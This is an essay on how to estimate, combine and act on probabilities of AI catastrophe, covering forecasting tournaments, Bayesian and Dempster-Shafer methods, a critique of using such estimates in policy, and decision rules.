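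In the AI debate, the assumption of a common prior is the one that most obviously fails, because the two sides start from different reference classes. If Colin had started at odds of 1 to 9 and Ruth knew it, they could still have worked out each other's likelihood ratios. But Colin would have ended at 18% and Ruth at 67%, and further conversation would not have brought them closer.

The other premises are also doubtful. A retired accountant with an excellent forecasting record can't list everything an AI researcher might have noticed in ten years of work. Few people update by Bayes' rule on a question they care about. Common knowledge of the credences is easier to approximate, because people can publish their numbers, but a published number is only informative if the reader trusts how its author arrived at it. Someone who thinks people go into AI safety because they were already alarmed will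 learn little from hearing that people in the field are alarmed.

If two people have exchanged credences and still disagree, at least one premise of Aumann's theorem does not hold for them. This does not show that either of them is irrational. If they think they are both good Bayesians who understand each other's evidence, they should look for the difference in their priors.

### Whether both people can be rational

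Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must agree, a view philosophers call uniqueness. De Finetti's followers held that they need not agree, which philosophers call permissivism.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If the same evidence made it rational to have either a 0.1% or a 25% credence that AI is dangerous, someone who had studied all of it could take a pill that gave her one of the two at random, and either would be rational. But the pill has no connection to whether AI is dangerous, so a belief formed that way seems arbitrary. White concludes that the evidence cannot support both credences.

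Permissivists reply that people can reasonably have different standards for weighing evidence. In *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013), Thomas Kelly argues that the aim of believing what is true conflicts with the aim of not believing what is false, and a person who cares more about avoiding error will require more evidence before believing anything. In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield argues that someone who thinks her own standards lead to the truth has a good reason to refuse a pill that would give her a belief at random. Schoenfield's reply is weakened by the fact that this person is judging her standards by those same standards.

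Uniqueness is hard to apply in practice because nobody has found a rule for picking the one correct prior. Laplace's rule requires somebody to decide what counts as a trial, so it is less neutral than it looks. White's supporters can answer that a correct prior may exist even if nobody knows how to calculate it, but such a prior is of little use to an analyst who has to write down a number.

The economist Robin Hanson offers a more usable test. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he argued that people can rationally keep different priors only if each believes their own came from a better process. If Colin's prior comes from his training, and he would have had Ruth's if he had studied in her department, he needs some reason to think his department was better informed. Both sides in the AI debate could apply this test to themselves. Many people concerned about AI risk came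 to the subject through communities that already considered it urgent, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where assuming little change often works well.

Permissivists do not have to accept every prior. A permissivist could consider 5% and 10% equally reasonable and still think that at least one of 0.1% and 25% is mistaken.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's earlier tournament was the largest attempt so far to test whether people with such different priors can persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or climate change. Participants first made private forecasts. They then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts.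 They could revise their own forecasts at every stage.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) considered them a poor fit for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also points out that a forecaster can't collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore set aside money to pay for accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and also gave prizes for the arguments that teammates found most useful.

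For its long-term questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this worked about as well on short-term questions as paying for accuracy, and both worked better than paying nothing. However, the tournament's main long-term figures are the participants' own beliefs, for which they were not directly paid.

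Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. Extinction here includes a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
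| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction by 2100 is only 8 times as high. The gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Karger thinks the right measure depends on how you want to use the forecasts. The ratio matters if you multiply the probability by the damage to compare costs and benefits. If you want to keep the risk below 1%, you need to know whether it is above or below 1%.

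The tournament also asked about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, and the specialists and superforecasters gave almost the same figure, about 0.004%. This suggests that the specialists are not simply more pessimistic about everything. Scientists have estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could use the same base rate. Nuclear war has no such record, and the specialists' figure for extinction from it was again about seven times the superforecasters'. You would expect this pattern if the disagreement came from the choice of reference class.

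The forecasters also differed in their broader outlook. Those who gave high forecasts for AI risk tended to give high forecasts for nuclear war and pandemics too. They may believe that the world is generally fragile, or that AI will make the other dangers worse. Karger says the data can't distinguish well-founded beliefs of this kind from mere optimism or pessimism.

After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. In odds, these are increases by factors of 4.5 and 3.1, so the two groups responded similarly to the same assumption. The gap still widened from about 2 percentage points to 5, as in the worked example. These are medians of small groups, with fewer than 25 specialists, and the follow-up question did not define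 extinction as precisely. But they suggest that most of the dispute would remain even if the groups agreed about when AGI will arrive.

### Why the two groups did not converge

The organisers expected discussion during the tournament to bring the forecasts together. Morris and the institute report that participants still disagreed nearly as much at the end on the questions that had divided them most. For extinction from AI by 2100, the specialists' forecast fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points because the specialists lowered their forecast, while the superforecasters moved slightly further from the specialists' view. Karger warns against reading much into the change, because many specialists dropped out during the tournament and news about AI safety may have affected those who stayed.

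Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully examining evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people seek evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they no longer risk being proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and overestimated other people's long-term forecasts.

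This explanation may be right, but others also fit the results. Perfect Bayesians with different priors would also have kept disagreeing unless the discussion produced very strong evidence. You would expect someone who believes that AI progress is exponential to make extreme forecasts only for the long term, since an exponential curve looks almost flat at the start. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, because the participants were predicting other people's views rather than the future. But a specialist whose colleagues are all worried about AI might honestly misjudge what strangers think.

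The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower forecasts. Among the top fifth of each group, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.09% for superforecasters and 0.24% for specialists. This is weak support for the sceptical side. The top fifth of the AI specialists was only five people, and superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew.

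The format may also have limited convergence. Participants argued by typing on a website, and Karger thought some exchanges were excellent while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But the more structured collaboration of 2023 also brought little convergence, so better conversation alone is probably not enough to produce agreement.

People may not have a settled prior. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and their median was 2%, between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. It then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events like being killed by lightning (roughly 1 in 300,000), and their median fell to 1 in 30 million. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may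 have meant only "very unlikely", in which case neither figure is good evidence of what they believed. Nobody has repeated this test with specialists or superforecasters.

### What a poor short-term record should do to a long-term prior

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

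| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median specialist thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought it would cost $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So specialists may generally expect faster change in their own field than outsiders do, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more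 accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The institute's newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public also tends to underestimate AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

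The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. This implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. In 2022, they had expected advanced AI in 2060, while specialists had expected it in 2046. The definitions and participants have changed, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower progress than experts.

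In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

Bayes' rule can show how much a record like this should matter. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gives a 90% probability to a "slow" model of AI, in which the risk of extinction by 2100 is 0.1%, and 10% to a "fast" model, in which it is 3%. Her overall estimate is 0.39%, close to the real median. Suppose also that the AI results had a probability of 9.7% under the slow model, matching the superforecasters' average forecast, and 24.6% under the fast model, matching the specialists' average. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.5 in favour of the fast model. Her probability for that model rises from 10% to 22%, and her estimate of extinction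 risk rises to 0.73%.

That treats the four results as one piece of evidence. If they were independent, she should multiply the four ratios, which gives about 65, and her estimate would rise to 2.6%, nearly as high as the specialists'. They aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models could explain all four. The right ratio is between 2.5 and 65, probably nearer 2.5.

Real superforecasters may have reason to move less than this. Even assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction was only 1%. Being wrong about the speed of AI therefore can't justify going much above 1%, unless it also makes them doubt their judgment about how dangerous AGI would be. The tournament's data give little reason for such doubt, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-term risk.

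The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A yes alone would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09.

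## Representing uncertainty by one probability, a range or separate grades of evidence

The superforecaster who gave a 0.39% chance of extinction had averaged two models of AI, one with a risk of 0.1% and one with a risk of 3%. A colleague who trusted a single model could also have reported 0.39%. Evidence of fast AI progress could change the superforecaster's estimate a lot without changing her colleague's, but readers couldn't tell that from the number alone. Some analysts therefore want to replace the single probability with a range, or to report the evidence for and against a claim separately.

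### The case for a single probability

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended single probabilities in the 1920s and 1930s with an argument about betting. Suppose Ruth has a 40% credence that there will be a blackout and a 50% credence that there won't. She would charge 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a blackout, and 50p for one that pays £1 if there isn't. Anyone who buys both pays her 90p and collects £1 whatever happens. If her credences added up to 110%, someone could sell her both tickets for £1.10 and pay out only £1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose credences obey the rules of probability.

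Even if Ruth never bets, the argument shows that she is inconsistent, because she values a guaranteed pound at 90p. A single probability is also convenient, because she can multiply it by the cost of a blackout, update it using Bayes' rule and check it against what happens.

The argument assumes that Ruth would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. She could instead refuse to pay more than 10p for the blackout ticket or to sell it for less than 40p, and nobody could then be certain of taking her money. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley treated such prices as lower and upper probabilities. So the betting argument rules out credences of 40% and 50% that should add up to 100%, but it doesn't rule out a range of 10% to 40%.

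### The case for a range

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities that a person uses in place of a single number. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave a well-known argument for it in 1982. In their example, a woman considers three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first well and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second, and she has heard that one player in the third is far better, but not which one. If she has to give a single probability that a particular player will win, she will say 50% for each match. With sets of probabilities, she could give 50% for the first match, the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second, and either nearly 0% or nearly 100% for the third.

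Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest interpreting a probability range by comparing it with coin tosses. If you think an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, you consider that outcome at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss. They also recommend reporting how strong the knowledge behind the figures is.

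Evidence about advanced AI is limited. Touzet and colleagues note that there is no historical data to draw on and that outside researchers lack access to the models' internal parameters. Developers also do not design a model's components by hand, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

A range can also narrow as evidence arrives. Laplace's rule of succession added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Walley's version allows the two imaginary trials to be any mixture of success and failure, so the chance of success on the next trial lies between

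s / (n + 2) and (s + 2) / (n + 2).

With no trials, the probability range is 0% to 100%. After 70 years without AGI, the range for the next year is 0% to 2.8%, with the 1.4% from Laplace's rule of succession in the middle.

An AI catastrophe has no trials to count, and ranges work less well in such cases. If you allow every prior between 0 and 1, no evidence will narrow your range, because some priors are so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence hardly moves them. The range can narrow only if you exclude the extreme priors, and your choice of end points may be as arbitrary as a single number. Evidence can even widen a range, as it widened the gap between the sceptic's 0.1% and the concerned person's 25%.

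### Elga's objection

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges are a bad guide to action. Suppose Colin's credence in a blackout runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers him two bets, one right after the other, and he knows both are coming. With bet A he loses £10 if there is a blackout and wins £15 if there isn't. With bet B he wins £15 if there is a blackout and loses £10 if there isn't. If he takes both, he is certain to gain £5.

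Bet A has an expected loss of £5 at a credence of 80%, and bet B has an expected loss of £7.50 at 10%. Colin's range includes both figures, so he could justify refusing each bet when it comes and end up with nothing. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%.

A natural reply is that Colin should plan ahead and treat the two bets as a package. But Elga asks why refusing bet A should oblige Colin to accept bet B, when refusing A doesn't change what B would pay. In *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answer that Elga's requirements for a sequence of choices are too strict, and that a person with a range of probabilities can still choose reasonably.

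Governments make decisions one at a time. A minister could refuse to fund AI safety research because the risk might be only 0.1%, and later refuse to support AI companies because the risk might be 25%, even if doing both would have left the country better off in either case. To avoid this, she needs a decision rule as well as a range of probabilities.

### Belief and Plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory measures the evidence on each side and leaves the rest unassigned. Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet that adds up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. For the die with three hidden faces, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a single probability, Lohn ignores the hidden faces and calculates C/(C + N), which is 1/3.

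In another of his examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives you an 80% Belief in his guilt. It gives you no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

Readers can't tell from a single probability which triplet its author had in mind. The concerned group's 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], if the group claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if it admits knowing almost nothing.

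Lohn relies on this freedom when he gives the sceptics and the concerned participants the same Belief, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned. His formula gives probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. But the formula is an assumption too, and other formulas are possible. Philippe Smets proposed splitting the ignorance evenly between the outcomes, which gives C + I/2, and Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy proposed dividing the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe. All three formulas agree when there is no ignorance.

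| Conversion | Star on the die | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/(C + N) | 33% | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |
| C + I/2 | 42% | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Ratio of Plausibilities | 44% | 33% | 50% | 1.5 |

Either of the other formulas removes most of the 250-fold gap. Lohn's formula also behaves strangely when ignorance is high. Swapping the first two figures in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] raises the probability from 25% to 75%, although only 0.4% of the weight rests on any evidence. With complete ignorance, the formula divides zero by zero.

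Lohn's conclusion still holds with the changed formula, but his explanation doesn't. If people split their ignorance evenly, both groups could still have a Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned. The sceptics would then be almost certain that there will be no catastrophe, whereas in Lohn's version they regard half of the question as unknown and give catastrophe a Plausibility of 50%. A policymaker would want to know which of these positions the sceptics hold, but can't work it out from their 0.1% estimate.

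Lohn suggests asking experts two more questions: how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur, and how certain they are that it won't. Answering them takes a minute, and nobody then has to choose a conversion formula.

### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A says 15% and expert B says 20%. Lohn shows how the result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainder is all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The chance that neither expert has found real evidence of catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, so their combined Belief is 0.32. Neither expert has offered evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 1.

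If both experts assign all their remaining weight to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the two agreeing weights by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

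Lohn also tries an intermediate case, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
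| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines the two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started from even odds, because each must then have found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 1%, each would have found strong evidence *for* catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 81%. An analyst who applies Dempster's rule to such figures therefore assumes a prior of 50%, probably without noticing.

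Both rules also require the experts' evidence to be independent. If the experts have read the same papers, the analyst should use opinion pooling, a formula for combining several people's probabilities. Lohn's version gives a Belief of 5.2% for the two experts who are each 30% reliable.

### Zadeh's paradox and Pearl's criticism

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly Dempster's rule can go wrong. In his example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and treats the rest as ignorance.

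Defenders of Dempster's rule say the fault lies in the inputs. The first doctor gave concussion exactly zero and the second gave meningitis zero, so if both are right, only a tumour remains. Bayes' rule would give the same diagnosis. If you consider each doctor 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%. This defence is good, but it means that a small change in how much you trust the doctors can reverse the diagnosis. The same could happen when combining the judgments of experts who flatly contradict each other about AI.

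Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of probabilistic reasoning in computers, made a more general criticism in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). Lohn quotes his remark that Belief and Plausibility are a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl also concluded that the available methods for combining evidence could not use that richness, and that beliefs updated with them were not a sound basis for decisions.

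One of his complaints, about reasoning by cases, can be illustrated with two coins. Someone puts a coin under a cup, and you have no idea which way up it is. You are about to toss a second, fair coin. Your Belief that the two will match is zero, because neither result of your toss would guarantee a match. If you lift the cup before tossing, your Belief becomes 50% whether you see heads or tails. You know this in advance, so it is hard to see why your Belief should be zero now. Ordinary probability gives 50% both before and after you lift the cup.

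Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results and calls this an important shortcoming. His main aim is to communicate risk better, and an analyst needs only the triplet to do that. Pearl's criticism applies mostly to how the analyst then uses the triplet.

### The argument against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on forecasts of AI risk. They largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they think the forecasts may be useful to academics and companies.

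Narayanan and Kapoor first argue from political legitimacy that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, for instance by limiting open releases of AI models, and that a risk estimate has no authority without a justification. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions, though people who live beside a planned reactor would probably place it on the builder.

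Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases can't support an estimate because none of them resembles human extinction by AI. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* makes a similar point about data. Extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a very low risk, but that would be the risk from current systems, not from the future ones that people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, so a defender of ranges could say that poor comparisons justify a wide range. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a range of 0.1% to 25% is too wide to be much use to a government.

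Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governance will develop. Touzet and colleagues propose detailed scenarios with a probability for each step. This would make expert judgments easier to inspect, but the analyst would still depend on those judgments.

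The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. In the institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation of a kind that anyone might offer. Still, both groups ranked AI above natural causes, with median estimates for AI roughly a hundred or more times the 0.004% they gave to natural causes. A government could use that ranking to set priorities without trusting either group's figure for AI, unless both groups have the same bias.

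Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster, can't show who is right about tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts, except never below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

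These figures are so large because only one event in a hundred in the mixture has a probability below 1%. If you asked only about one-in-a-million events, the task would be much easier. Someone who gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance should think it 95% likely that at least one will happen, so if none did, that would be strong evidence against those forecasts. The tournament provided a little evidence of this kind, since it asked many questions about rare events that did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that someone who is good at forecasting ordinary rare events may still be bad at forecasting extinction, and this objection is harder to answer.

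Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers, and perhaps forecasters. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess low, but leave these out because they think advocates of restrictions should carry the burden of proof. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, which is at least some evidence that the estimates could be too low.

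Their last premise is that, with billions of lives at risk, the difference between a 0.01% and a 1% probability could lead a government that maximises expected value to halt AI development. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. This is mainly an objection to maximising expected value, and a government that used a different decision rule could still consider the probabilities.

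Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and forecasts of nearer events such as economic effects. The reader who thought the risk could be higher or lower than estimated wanted such policies to work if the risk is high as well.

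### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Some decisions can be made without a probability. In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The examples below apply them to the AI system that runs the electricity grid, using invented figures.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
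| 0 | That a hazard exists | A software fault could cause a blackout |
| 1 | The worst case | The whole region loses power for a month |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Power returns within five days |
| 3 | A best estimate | There is a 1% chance of a major blackout in ten years |
| 4 | One curve of probability against damage | 1% for a day or more, 0.1% for a week or more |
| 5 | Several curves, one for each set of assumptions | 1% for a day or more if engineers can take over, 10% if they can't |

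A higher level takes more work and isn't always better. If a cheap switch would remove the hazard, level 0 is enough to justify installing it. Levels 1 and 2 suit a company that has to plan for emergencies, although people can always imagine a worse case and will disagree about what is "plausible".

The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters most in disputes about AI. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers can take over. At level 4 it would average the estimates for the two cases and report 5.5%, which is enough if it only wants the best expected result. At level 5 it would also see that the risk depends on whether the engineers can take over, and it could test this with a drill before deciding. Similarly, Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but preferred to show the full distribution,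 because averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe are at level 3. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could still ask governments for levels 0 to 2.

### One trial, two readings

The choice of representation matters even when the data are good. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading chatbots or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

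The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the models gave "no significant uplift".

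That is correct, but it is not good evidence that chatbots don't help, because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran another analysis, which they had not planned in advance, using a Bayesian model that combined results from all five tasks and started from weak priors. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that people with chatbots were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. People with chatbots were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

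The single estimate, a 1.42-fold uplift, suggests that chatbots help, but the range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports some confidence that there was no large effect and signs of a modest one. This summary fits the range better than either "no uplift" or "1.4-fold uplift".

In a personal commentary for METR (2026), co-author Luca Righetti writes that the trial's result surprised most experts and superforecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Before the results were known, a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them. The ratio of these rates, 2.25, is within the Bayesian range, but the predicted difference was 15 percentage points and the observed difference was slightly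 below zero. Even a ratio of 2.35, the upper end of the model's range for the three core tasks, would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate only to about 16%.

The range also leaves out uncertainty about later chatbots and more practised users, because it covers only chance variation among beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one of the core tasks, the original analysis suggested that 56 people with chatbots had chosen suitable materials but only 12 had then succeeded, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the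 same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, possibly one outside the published range.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the 2025 trial results and one another's forecasts. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters barely change their estimates in response to evidence, at least for a risk that researchers can partly test in a laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that forecasters would drift towards published estimates, and because these forecasters saw the trial results and the other forecasts together, nobody can tell which led them to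 change their estimates.

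## When people share a belief but differ on how to act

Someone who says "the risk is high" usually means that a harm has a certain probability and that people should not accept that probability. The first claim is a belief, but the second depends on a decision rule. Lina Khan considered her 15% estimate optimistic, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not. Agreeing on the probability would not have settled that dispute. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, one of the sceptics called a 1% risk high.

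### Five decision rules

Suppose Ruth and Colin's electricity company can give the AI system full control of the grid, give it control but pay engineers to stand by, or leave the engineers in charge. The table shows what the company would gain or lose over ten years, in millions of pounds, compared with leaving the engineers in charge.

| Option | Software is sound | Software is faulty |
|---|---|---|
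| Full AI control | +200 | −800 |
| AI control with standby engineers | +160 | −40 |
| Engineers in charge | 0 | 0 |

AI control saves £200 million, but faulty software would cause a blackout costing £1,000 million. Standby engineers cost £40 million and would limit the cost of a blackout to £200 million.

To maximise expected value, the company multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the chance of faulty software is 1%, full AI control is worth 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 800, or £190 million, and the standby option is worth £158 million. If the chance is 10%, full AI control is worth £100 million and the standby option £140 million.

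Worst-case avoidance, also called maximin, means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcomes here are −800, −40 and 0, so the company leaves the engineers in charge. This rule does not depend on probability, so the company would make the same choice even if the chance of a fault were one in a billion.

Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best in the same circumstances. If the software is sound, the three options fall short of the best by 0, 40 and 200. If it is faulty, they fall short by 800, 40 and 0. These shortfalls are the regrets. The largest for each option is 800, 40 and 200 respectively, so the company chooses standby engineers, the option with the smallest of the three.

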